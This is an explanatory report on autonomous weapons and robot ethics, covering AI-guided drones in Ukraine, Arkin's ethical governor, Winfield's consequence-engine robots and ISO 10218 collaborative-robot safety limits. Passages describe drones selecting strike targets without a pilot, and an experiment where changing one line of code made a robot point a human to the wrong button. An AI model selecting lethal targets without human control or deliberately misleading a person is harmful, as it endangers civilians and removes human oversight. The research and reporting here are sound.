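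The ministry's statements vary on what the person decides. In June 2026 it announced interceptor drones that chase incoming Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. According to Outlook India, the ministry explained that the operator selects the target and gives the command to engage, after which the drone does the rest. In September the ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes trials the ministry ran that month, in which a drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it while the pilot kept hands off the controls. This time the ministry said that a human makes the decision to use the technology. That may just be loose phrasing, but taken literally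 it is a weaker assurance than the one in June, because Kokhanovskyy's colleagues also made that decision when they launched ten quadcopters at Bakhmut.

Most AI guidance in this war does satisfy the stricter version. Soldiers call it last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and marks a target, and the software stays locked on it for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its connection in November 2025 and still hit the Russian tank its pilot had selected.

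### Russia's V2U

Russia has tackled the same problem with the V2U, a drone that searches for targets on its own. It has been in combat since February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence took one apart that year and found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for civilian robotics and machine vision. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the drone navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable. OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025) places it in the Sumy region, in north-eastern Ukraine, and cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that it is autonomous.

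Early V2Us carried a wireless adapter. Versions from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication, McAuliffe writes, and she takes this to mean that operators had no control over them. Nobody can call back a drone that has no receiver, but a person could still have chosen its target before launch, as with older cruise missiles that fly without any contact. To show that software chose the target, investigators need the software, or at least a list of the objects it looks for.

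The most alarming reports about the V2U have the weakest support. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) records attacks on groups of people, including at markets. It is an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the entries as its official view. If the attacks happened as described, a drone trained to find people could have picked out a crowd, or one trained to find lorries could have picked out a delivery van beside the stalls. The drone could also have been aiming at something else and missed. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and no one can tell which is right without the drone's software.

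Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, has repeatedly written that Russia also uses the V2U to train the neural network that the drone uses to recognise objects, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He thinks both armies are at an early stage of testing autonomous target selection in combat. This fits the CSIS judgement that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy, although McAuliffe counts the V2U as a fully autonomous drone that Russia fielded in early 2025. CSIS and McAuliffe seem to disagree mainly about when a long series of combat tests counts as fielding.

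### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Beskrestnov was warning about a Molniya that Ukrainians had recently found. The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia makes in large numbers, but this one had no control antenna, only a camera and a computer on board. Until then, Beskrestnov had seen that arrangement only in the V2U. Russia had begun test flights of AI-guided Molniyas in May 2026, and on 6 July one of them killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

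The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. The drone was one of about six that operators had sent against a petrol station 14 km from the front line. Investigators believe the software was then meant to pick the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries. Officials first reported two dead and nine injured.

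Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that the Ukrainian specialists concluded no pilot was involved because the drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and the group gave off no radio signals. The drones' Jetson Orin computers had no encryption, so specialists could open the stored terrain images and read the code, which specified the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs were Jetson Orins, and said that it does not sell them in Russia or design them for military use.

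This evidence is much better than the evidence for Libya or Bakhmut, but it has gaps. Everyone who examined the wreckage works for or with one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that its drones choose targets. The reporters saw and photographed the largely intact remains of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Most importantly, that drone crashed before anyone could see what it would have done. Investigators reasonably inferred that it had chosen a propane tank, based on the tanks at the petrol station and the list of objects in the code.

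Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also uses the term "fully autonomous", whereas McAuliffe writes of "partial autonomy" because people picked the general area and software picked only the final strike point. Accounts also differ on what the operators told the drone to do. In Meduza's version, an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and the drone selects a part of it to hit, which is close to last-mile autonomy with a loosely defined target. In the Hindustan Times version, the operators chose only an area and the drone had to search it for a type of object it could recognise, which meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The code that Ukrainian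 specialists describe is compatible with both versions.

Whichever label fits, the people at the foot of the wall were killed by a navigation failure in a drone that people had sent to attack a petrol station in a city. Their deaths had little to do with a machine deciding to kill people. The software was apparently looking for tanks of gas, and being better at telling civilians from fighters would not have saved anyone. Nobody had the chance to intervene. A pilot with a video picture might have seen the building in time, or seen the people and turned away, although a pilot ordered to blow up a petrol station might equally have flown on.

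The choice of propane tanks gives some indication of how the weapon can fail next time. This kind of computer vision learns categories from thousands of labelled images, and it can learn "person" or "military truck" as easily as "propane tank". Changing the category takes new software but doesn't visibly change the drone. From a distance, a Molniya that picks its own target can look identical to one whose operator marked the target beforehand. Investigators could tell them apart in Zaporizhzhia because Russia had left the computer unencrypted, which it can easily correct. Diplomats negotiating limits on such weapons at the UN would have the same difficulty checking whether anyone kept to them.

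Zaporizhzhia's defenders have started trying to confuse the drone's image recognition. They have hung roughly 240 miles of netting in and around the city and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks. Ordinary drone detectors pick up radio signals, so they can't detect a drone that sends none.

The table below compares the cases. The sentry gun entries describe how armies and makers say the guns work, and the drone entries describe particular attacks or, for the V2U, reported use.

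| Weapon or attack | What people fixed beforehand | What the machine chose | Could anyone stop it? | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1, South Korea | The guarded strip and the access code | Whom to track; possibly whether to fire | Yes, by Samsung Techwin's 2010 account | Poor: the accounts conflict |
| Super aEgis II | The guarded area and the password | Whom to track | Yes, an operator must permit firing | Fair: the maker's own account |
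| Israel's Gaza border guns | The guarded area | No lethal decision; an operator fires | Yes, while the link works | Fair: military and press accounts |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Possibly which retreating forces to attack | Disputed | Poor: an ambiguous UN passage and the maker's denial |
| Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | The search area and the attack mode | Every target | No, once the drones went autonomous | Poor: an absent supplier's word and a later inspection |
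| V2U, from 2025 | Terrain images and, presumably, object types | Reportedly the target | Not in versions without a receiver | Fair for the hardware, poor for individual attacks |
| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | The petrol station and the object types | The exact aim point, probably propane tanks | No | Good for the lack of a pilot, fair for the choice of target; all from one side |

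## Can rules of engagement be written into a robot's software?

Armies already give soldiers written limits on the use of force, so an obvious way to restrain an armed robot is to program the same limits into it. Limits on when and where it may use force require only a clock and a map, but others depend on things no sensor measures, such as what a stranger is about to do or how many civilian deaths a target could justify.

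### What the rules contain

Rules of engagement are based on law, politics and the needs of the mission, according to the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a guide for military lawyers. Some of the rules restate the law of war, such as the ban on destroying religious or cultural property. Others are political, and may forbid an attack on a lawful target because of how it would look abroad. Commanders add more rules for each mission, such as withholding a particular weapon or letting a unit on a training exercise fire only in self-defence. The full US standing rules are secret, and most soldiers know them only from a short version, often on a pocket card.

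Troops may fire at people because of who they are or what they are doing. Once a senior authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or too sick or wounded to fight. Troops may also fire at anyone who commits a hostile act, which includes using force to obstruct the troops' mission, or who shows hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. According to the handbook, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and troops must judge imminence from all the facts they know at the time.

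A program can test some of these rules far more easily than others:

| Rule | What the software has to work out | Can a program test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only inside a marked zone | Where the target is | Yes, while positioning works |
| Fire only between set times | The time | Yes |
| Use only certain weapons | Which weapon it is about to fire | Yes |
| Spare hospitals, mosques and similar sites | How far the target is from each site | Yes, for sites on its map |
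| Attack members of a declared hostile force | Whether the person belongs to it | Only as well as it can recognise members |
| Spare people who are surrendering or wounded | The person's gestures and condition | Sometimes |
| Respond to a hostile act | Who used force, and against whom | Sometimes; a shot is easier to detect than its source |
| Respond to hostile intent | What the person is about to do | Only through a stand-in such as speed or distance |
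| Avoid excessive civilian harm | The expected harm and the target's value | Only with values that a person supplies |

The driver of a car speeding towards a checkpoint may be a suicide bomber, or may have missed the sign or lost the brakes. Software can measure speed and distance, so a programmer could define hostile intent as driving faster than 60 km/h within 100 metres of the checkpoint. But that is a different rule from the one on the soldier's card, and it would always classify the driver with failed brakes as hostile. South Korea's sentry gun reportedly used a similar substitute, an access code in place of a judgement about who an intruder was.

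Soldiers often have to judge intent quickly because waiting could get them killed. A robot could wait, because an army can accept losing it. But self-defence under the US rules includes defending other US forces nearby, so a robot that patrolled with infantry would still have to judge who was about to attack them.

Rules of engagement can also change quickly in the first days of an operation. An army would therefore need a fast way to update its robots, which it could also use to remove limits on what they do.

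### Why Asimov's laws do not help

The best-known rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) cite the first law, which forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second law requires the robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Winfield and his colleagues remark that nobody has seriously proposed building real robots this way.

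An armed robot would break Asimov's first law, which forbids harming humans, whenever it used its weapons on people as intended. For an unarmed robot, the laws set an order of priority but leave out almost everything an engineer needs, such as which sensor readings count as a human, or how likely and how serious a harm has to be. The first law also forbids allowing harm through inaction, and this clause has no limit, so a household robot that followed it literally would leave its chores to look for people to rescue. The law's two requirements can also conflict. A robot may have to knock someone over to keep them from walking into a hole, and the law provides no way to compare the two harms.

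### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, started from the law of war and the rules of a particular mission, which are written for people with weapons. The US Army Research Office supported the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The work produced a prototype "ethical governor" that ran in a simulator called MissionLab. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

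Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as a component bolted on between the robot's controller and its motors and weapons. It handles a proposed attack in six steps:

1. The robot's controller proposes an action, such as bombing a convoy.
2. The governor converts sensor data, maps and mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
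3. It compares the robot's certainty about the target with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot may not fire, but it can move to get a better view.
4. It checks the prohibitions, and blocks the attack if even one applies.
5. It checks the obligations, and blocks the attack unless at least one requires force.
6. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with little civilian harm, and blocks the attack if it finds no acceptable combination.

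The design keeps prohibitions from the law of war in a long-term store, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. It keeps rules for the current mission in a separate store that commanders can refill each time. Every rule has a plain-language description, a note of its legal origin, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition. For example, the rule protecting cultural property applies when the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

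US commanders may generally use any available weapon unless a rule restricts it. Step 5 reverses this default by having the governor forbid lethal force unless a rule requires it. This makes the robot more restrained than a soldier in one respect, but a soldier who is allowed to fire can still decide not to. The governor has no category for attacks that are permitted but optional, so the robot attacks whenever all the conditions hold.

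Arkin's notation expresses the same procedure. The symbol *ρ* stands for the response that the robot is about to make, and *P*(l-unethical) for the set of all lethal responses that break a rule. The requirement is that *ρ* ∉ *P*(l-unethical), which means that no response reaching the weapons may belong to that set. If a proposed response does belong to it, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with ø, the null response, which means doing nothing. Each thing the robot detects has a category, such as "combatant", and a certainty *λ*. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of course slides on Arkin's work, gives the rule for doubtful cases: if *λ* is below the threshold *τ*, the response is ø. Altogether, the robot may fire only if:

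- *λ* ≥ *τ*;
- every prohibition in the set *C*(forbidden) is false;
- at least one obligation in the set *C*(obligate) is true; and
- some weapon and position keep the expected harm within the permitted level.

Missing information affects these conditions differently. When the robot cannot tell what a target is, *λ* is low and it holds fire. But when a hospital is missing from its map, the software does not generate the statement that the target is near a medical facility. As Arkin's algorithm is written, the prohibition then evaluates to false and the attack can go ahead near the hospital.

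### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone ordered to hunt enemy troops, small convoys and tanks inside marked kill zones. In one test, loosely modelled on a real event, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. For the demonstration, its controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. The governor confirmed that the group was inside a kill zone and that the drone had identified it with enough certainty. But the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack, reported the reason, and let the drone resume its mission.

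The rule that stopped the attack protected the cemetery rather than the mourners. If the same group had been walking along a road elsewhere in the kill zone, the rule would not have applied. Many people would object to bombing a funeral procession wherever it was, and someone would have to write another rule to prohibit that.

A second test involved a trade-off. The drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition ruled out the attack altogether, and one of the mission's rules required attacks on convoys, so the governor went on to choose a weapon. The team invented the figures for each weapon. Against a small convoy, a chain gun had a 2% chance of success, a Hellfire missile 20%, and a 500-pound bomb 90%. The gun could harm civilians within 1 foot, the missile within 20 feet, and the bomb within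 2,000 feet.

The team had also made up a table of how much harm to civilians and their property was acceptable, based on the target's military importance from 1 to 5. Level 1 justified no harm, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. The convoy was at level 2. The governor rejected release positions from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building. It then found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi, and it approved the attack.

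A Hellfire missile might have spared the taxi, but the algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable one, so it never evaluated the missile. It minimises harm across the possible positions for one weapon, not across all weapons. A commander could defend using the more effective weapon, given how rarely the missile would have destroyed the convoy, but this is a moral decision that is implicit in the search order. Waiting for the taxi to leave was not an option either, because the algorithm searched only weapons and positions.

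In both tests, the simulation supplied the facts that would be hardest to obtain in a war. The drone already had the locations of the cemetery and the hospital and the blast radius of each weapon, and it could identify the enemy and the taxi with confidence. A person had decided how important the targets were, and Arkin confirmed to Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that a human assigns that value. When the software checked for excessive harm, it was therefore looking up a judgement a person had already made. The tests show that the logic gives the intended answers when its inputs are right.

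### Overrides and "guilt"

Arkin's design also includes a responsibility advisor, which lets people overrule the governor in either direction. Arkin described one control to Communications of the ACM as a big red "don't shoot" button. The opposite override applies when the robot refuses to fire and the operator insists. The advisor explains the refusal, requires two people to approve the attack, and notifies military lawyers, who can review the attack afterwards. Arkin hoped that this would discourage illegal attacks.

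*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the project's final report to the Army, includes a survey in which 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The prototype gives the robot a weaker right, because two people can overrule it.

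The third part, the ethical adaptor, takes weapons away from a robot that has caused more damage than it predicted. It uses a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they make clear that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage with its estimate. The number goes up if the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, and also if operators criticise the attack. It cannot come down during a mission unless an operator intervenes. As it rises, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first, and at a maximum value it loses all of them until people have reviewed what happened.

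In the team's example, an uncrewed helicopter bombed a target and predicted no civilian harm. Ground troops then found two dead civilians, and a nearby building was badly damaged. The adaptor calculated:

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The first term inside the brackets counts the two deaths, with a weight of 1 each. The 50 is for civilian deaths beyond what the target justified, and the 25 is for excessive damage to buildings. The factor of 0.75 applies because the mission was of medium importance; for an important mission it would be 0.5, so the same mistake would add less to the score. The maximum score was 100. At 57.75, the helicopter lost its bombs, and after a second attack killed more civilians than predicted, it lost its missiles and gun as well. The death of a single friendly soldier would have had infinite weight and disabled all its weapons at once.

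Arkin and colleagues stress that the weights are arbitrary placeholders, but the structure matters more than the numbers. The two deaths contributed 1.5 points, and the other 56.25 came from harm beyond the permitted level. Civilian deaths that the robot had predicted need not raise the score at all. The variable mostly measures how wrong the robot's forecasts were, so it is useful for catching a faulty sensor or an out-of-date map but is a poor measure of how much harm the robot has done.

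The adaptor also works only if someone counts the dead and the robot survives to attack again. Near Bakhmut, people inspected the area only after the test was over. Drones like the Kargu-2 and the Molniya explode on their targets, so a score stored in one would be destroyed with it. An army could get round this by keeping one score for a whole group of drones, but that would require the kind of communications link that jamming cuts.

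### Robots that predict outcomes

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, built robots that choose actions by simulating their consequences. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argues that this kind of ethics is easier to engineer because software can estimate consequences, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. Arkin's governor uses both duties and consequences. It first rules out prohibited attacks, then compares the consequences of those that remain.

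Winfield and colleagues used small wheeled robots in an arena with a virtual hole in the floor. One robot, called A, had the simulator, which they call a consequence engine. Another, H, stood in for a human and could not detect the hole. The paper illustrates the method with four possible moves, scored for danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the human | Predicted result |
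|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | A bumps into the human and stops the fall |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

If every move leaves the human equally safe, A does whatever is safest for itself. Otherwise it picks the move that is least dangerous for the human, which here is the collision. This resolves the conflict inside Asimov's first law by assigning numbers to the bruise and the fall, although the programmers had to choose those numbers. In the real experiments, A simulated about 30 possible moves every half second, each ten seconds ahead.

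Alone in the arena, robot A always avoided the hole. When H, a robot standing in for a human, headed for the hole, A cut across its path and diverted it every time. The team then added a second stand-in human, so that two were heading for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in about 58% of the runs and both in 9%, and lost both in about 14 runs. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes one of these failures as "dithering". A's rule favoured neither robot, and A kept recalculating and trying to save both until it was too late to save either.

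Most of the successes were due to chance. Small differences in starting position and timing sometimes led A to detect one danger before the other, and it then went to that robot. An arbitrary rule, such as committing to whichever danger it detected first, would probably have saved more robots. Besides predicting consequences accurately, A needed a way to settle a tie and stick to its choice.

The robots relied heavily on outside computers. An overhead camera system tracked them, a laptop ran the simulation, and A's model of the arena was programmed in advance. According to the electronics magazine Elektor, Winfield himself says the robot must sense the world well enough for its internal model to match it.

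Mathematical checking can show that such a robot follows its rule. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, built a model of the consequence engine and verified that it chooses actions that keep humans out of harm's way whenever it can. They note that someone else must first decide the ethical priorities. The proof covers only how the robot gets from its priorities and predictions to an action, not whether those priorities and predictions are right.

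Nor does it stop anyone from changing the priorities. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had one humanoid robot help another, which stood in for a human, to choose between two buttons. Only the helper was told which button was correct. It could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one, and it predicted where each robot would end up in each case. The software gave each robot a score *q*, close to 1 if it ended up well away from the wrong button and close to 0 if it ended up on it. A single line of code then determined the helper's character:

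- the helpful robot maximised *q*(human);
- the competitive robot maximised *q*(robot);
- the aggressive robot maximised −*q*(human).

The helpful version of the robot waved the human away from the wrong button. The competitive version ignored the human and went to the correct button. The version with a minus sign in front of the human's score pointed to the wrong button whenever the human was heading for the correct one. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that regulation and law will be needed. They considered making robots check their rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker.

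The argument is that making a robot ethical also makes it more capable of harm. This is more specific than the point that anybody who can edit a robot's code can make it dangerous. To protect people, a robot needs to predict what they will do and what will hurt them, and the same predictions make it better at hurting them. The ethical governor has a similar problem, because someone could use its map of hospitals to avoid as a list of targets.

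### When the facts are wrong

The main objection to all these designs is that the rules depend on correct classification. If the software labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor will check the kill zone, nearby buildings and choice of weapon, then approve killing the farmer. The certainty threshold helps only if the classifier's certainty matches how often it is right, and a classifier that did well in tests can be badly overconfident where fighters are rare.

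Arkin and colleagues concede much of this. They write that telling legitimate targets from others with the accuracy they assume is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expect robots to surpass people eventually because robots can process information faster, carry more kinds of sensor, and combine data from many viewpoints. That is plausible for finding a hidden gun or reading a vehicle's markings, but less convincing for judging status and intent, which are often not visible from any angle.

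Arkin's better reply is to restrict where the robots operate. According to the interview with Weng, the project never tried to encode all the laws of war. Arkin would use such robots only for narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and only in intense fighting between states, not against insurgents. In such fighting, a larger share of the people a robot meets are fighters, and fewer fighters dress as civilians. But commanders have to impose this restriction, and they may not respect it even in a war between states. Russia's drones in Zaporizhzhia, for example, were attacking a petrol station in a city.

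Arkin also kept machine learning out of the design because he feared that a robot would start to generalise its targets in the field. Keeping it out is harder now that drones recognise objects with trained neural networks. A governor could still apply fixed, readable rules, but it would rely on information from a network that is neither fixed nor readable.

The prototype was never meant for the battlefield, and the project ended around 2010. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) wrote that most work on robot ethics had not gone beyond theory or simulation. They knew of only two efforts that had put moral principles into real robots, one of them Winfield's.

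Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School took a less ambitious approach. The philosopher George Lucas, who worked with them, dismissed the debate about machines with humanlike moral reasoning as science fiction. Lucas (2013) argued that engineers should instead build machines that work reliably and comply with the law, and hold off until they can. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) similarly criticised Arkin's approach for relying on artificial intelligence that did not yet exist. The criticism seems unfair to the governor, which is a short series of logical checks, but the perception it needs did not exist.

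One method is to break a mission into tasks that can only succeed or fail, and to set out in advance what follows in each case. In one example, an underwater vehicle searches area A, takes a sample there if the search succeeds, searches area B, meets a second vehicle and goes to a recovery point. If it fails to get the sample, it goes straight to the recovery point. That plan allows 18 sequences of success and failure, few enough for a person to check every one before launch. An officer can then approve the orders and reasonably accept legal responsibility for any errors in them.

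Ethical constraints become extra yes-or-no conditions on each task, such as whether the vehicle is outside a hazardous area. If the answer is no, the task counts as failed and the vehicle follows the plan's branch for failure. The vehicle can also abandon the mission or refer the question to a commander, for example when an enemy submarine escapes into a marine reserve where pursuit is illegal. This is easier at sea because charts show most fixed structures and few civilians are under water.

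Testing every branch of a plan does not test the data the vehicle will get from its sensors. In the published trial runs, the program displayed "Ethical execution possible?" before each task, and a person typed yes or no. The method allows sensor data to replace the typed answer, but only for questions that sensor data can settle, and hostile intent is harder to detect than a marked zone.

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a study funded by the weapons maker Raytheon, applied the approach to four naval scenarios. In the first three, robots recovered a sailor who had fallen overboard, followed a drifting lifeboat, and defended a merchant ship from pirates. In the fourth and hardest, an enemy made a hospital ship give off the electronic signals of a warship. A swarm of robots that reacted immediately would attack the hospital ship, which would be a war crime.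 A ban on attacking hospital ships would not prevent this, because the software would have classified the ship as a warship.

In the study, the ship is protected by a rule that a person must confirm the identification and authorise lethal force. This rule is easy to program, since the software only has to check whether authorisation has arrived. It works only if messages can get through and the person has better information than the robot, or at least reason to doubt the signals. The study proposes encryption and digital signatures to protect orders sent over long distances and unreliable links. These can prove that an order is genuine, but they cannot get it through complete jamming. A robot that followed the rule would then have to hold fire, even if the ship really was a warship.

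## What keeps robots that share space with people from hurting them?

Engineers can keep factory robots from hurting people by setting limits on distance, speed and force, so they rarely have to program the robots to judge a stranger's intentions. An arm that stops before anyone can reach it, or that touches people too gently to injure them, can respond to everyone in the same way.

Both methods are part of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's 2025 edition with the one from 2011. The older edition named the methods but gave almost no detail. A separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, added formulas and limits in 2016, and the new edition absorbed most of it. The distance calculation is now in a binding annex, while the contact limits are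 in an advisory one that installers can't easily ignore because the main text refers to them.

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. An arm that is harmless with a padded gripper can be dangerous when it holds a blade.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

The robot has to come to rest before a person reaches it, so the gap between them must cover everything that happens from the sensor reading to the standstill. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) defines the terms of the calculation:

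*S* = *S*(h) + *S*(r) + *S*(s) + *C* + *Z*(d) + *Z*(r)

- *S*(h) is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and brakes, which is the person's speed times the reaction time plus the stopping time.
- *S*(r) is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, which is its speed times the reaction time.
- *S*(s) is the robot's stopping distance once it brakes.
- *C* is the intrusion distance, an allowance for how far a hand can get past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
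- *Z*(d) and *Z*(r) are margins for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop, covers 0.2 m while braking, and has 0.2 m of allowances in total. The separation must then be at least:

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 m

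The person's own walking accounts for 0.8 m of this, so slow reactions are expensive. Each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 m, because the two are closing at 2.6 m/s. Lower speed helps considerably, since a slower robot also stops sooner. With the same brakes, reaction time and allowances, the distances are:

| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Person's travel | Required separation |
|---|---|---|---|
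| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.32 m | 0.56 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.48 m | 0.78 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.80 m | 1.30 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.8 s | 1.44 m | 2.64 m |

The distance a robot must keep from people depends heavily on how fast engineers expect them to move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumed that people would move at 0.8 m/s, given the size of the workspace, and that the robot would move at no more than 0.3 m/s. If the arm brakes steadily, the paper's figures give a separation of about 0.35 m. If people moved at 1.6 m/s, the same robot would need about 0.53 m. Someone who trips and falls towards the arm may be moving faster than the engineers assumed.

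In a typical factory cell, a laser scanner near the floor monitors two zones around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes one such arrangement. The robot runs at full speed while the outer warning zone is empty, slows in proportion as someone comes closer, and stops when they enter the inner protective zone. If the inner boundary were at 1.3 m and the outer one at 2.3 m, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 1.8 m away. The paper also proposes tracking where staff stand over time and adjusting the zones to save space and reduce lost production.

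Lost production also affects safety, because an owner whose robot keeps stopping has a reason to shrink the zones or switch the scanner off.

### Limiting the force of contact

The alternative, called power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but keeps the contact mild. The limits come from pain thresholds, the force or pressure at which contact starts to hurt. These thresholds differ across the body, so the standard's table covers 29 regions.

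The table also separates two kinds of contact. In a quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part against something, such as a hand against a work surface, and the person can't pull away. In a transient contact, the robot hits a body part that is free to recoil. People can generally tolerate more force in a brief knock than in a lasting squeeze.

Limits based on pain are cautious, since contact usually starts to hurt well before it injures. But a limit set for adults at work may be too high for a toddler or an elderly person with fragile skin.

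A force limit has to become a speed limit before a controller can use it. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how this works. The body region acts like a spring of stiffness *k*, so a maximum force *F* corresponds to a maximum energy of *F*²/2*k*. The energy of the collision depends on the robot's speed and on the effective masses of the robot, *m*(r), and of the body region, *m*(h). Setting the two energies equal gives:

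*v*(max) = *F* / √(*μk*), where *μ* = *m*(r)*m*(h) / (*m*(r) + *m*(h))

In an invented example, the force limit is 200 N, the body region has a stiffness of 20,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg, and the robot has a mass of 10 kg. The energy limit is then 1 joule, and the robot may move at up to 0.5 m/s. If the region were four times as stiff, as a bony part might be, the speed limit would fall to 0.25 m/s.

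The risk of injury depends on pressure as well as force, because a narrow edge concentrates the same force on less skin. The standard therefore recommends rounding edges, enlarging contact surfaces and padding them. Installers must now also measure the forces and pressures in the finished application, which requires special instruments. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to raise costs even for simple installations, and think that keeping robots and people apart will often remain the better method for fast work.

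### Filtering the robot's commands

Both methods can run inside a safety filter, a controller that alters a robot's commands when they would take it outside a safe region. One common way to build such a filter is a control barrier function. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For separation, the simplest choice is:

*h* = *d* − *d*(min)

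Here *d* is the distance to the person and *d*(min) is the smallest distance allowed. The filter then requires *h* to fall no faster than a fixed rate *γ* times its current value:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The robot may therefore approach quickly while it is far away, but it must slow down as it gets closer. With a rate of 1 per second, a distance of 2 m and a minimum distance of 0.5 m, *h* is 1.5 m and the gap may shrink at up to 1.5 m/s. If the person is standing still, the robot may approach at that speed. At 1 m away it may approach at only 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m it may not approach at all.

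If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks too fast even with the robot at rest, so the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s or more. If the person keeps coming, it must retreat at 1.1 m/s by the time they are 1 m apart, which an arm bolted to the floor can't do for long. At some point no permissible command is left. In that case, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, have the robot brake as hard as it can. A person can still walk into a stationary arm, but that is usually much less dangerous than being hit by a moving one.

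The simple version also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose the robot is approaching a motionless person at the permitted 1.5 m/s, and at 2 m the person starts walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. With the reaction time and brakes from the earlier example, the robot travels another 0.6 m before it stops, while the person covers 1.12 m. They end up 0.28 m apart, well below the 0.5 m minimum, even though *h* was well above zero when the person started walking.

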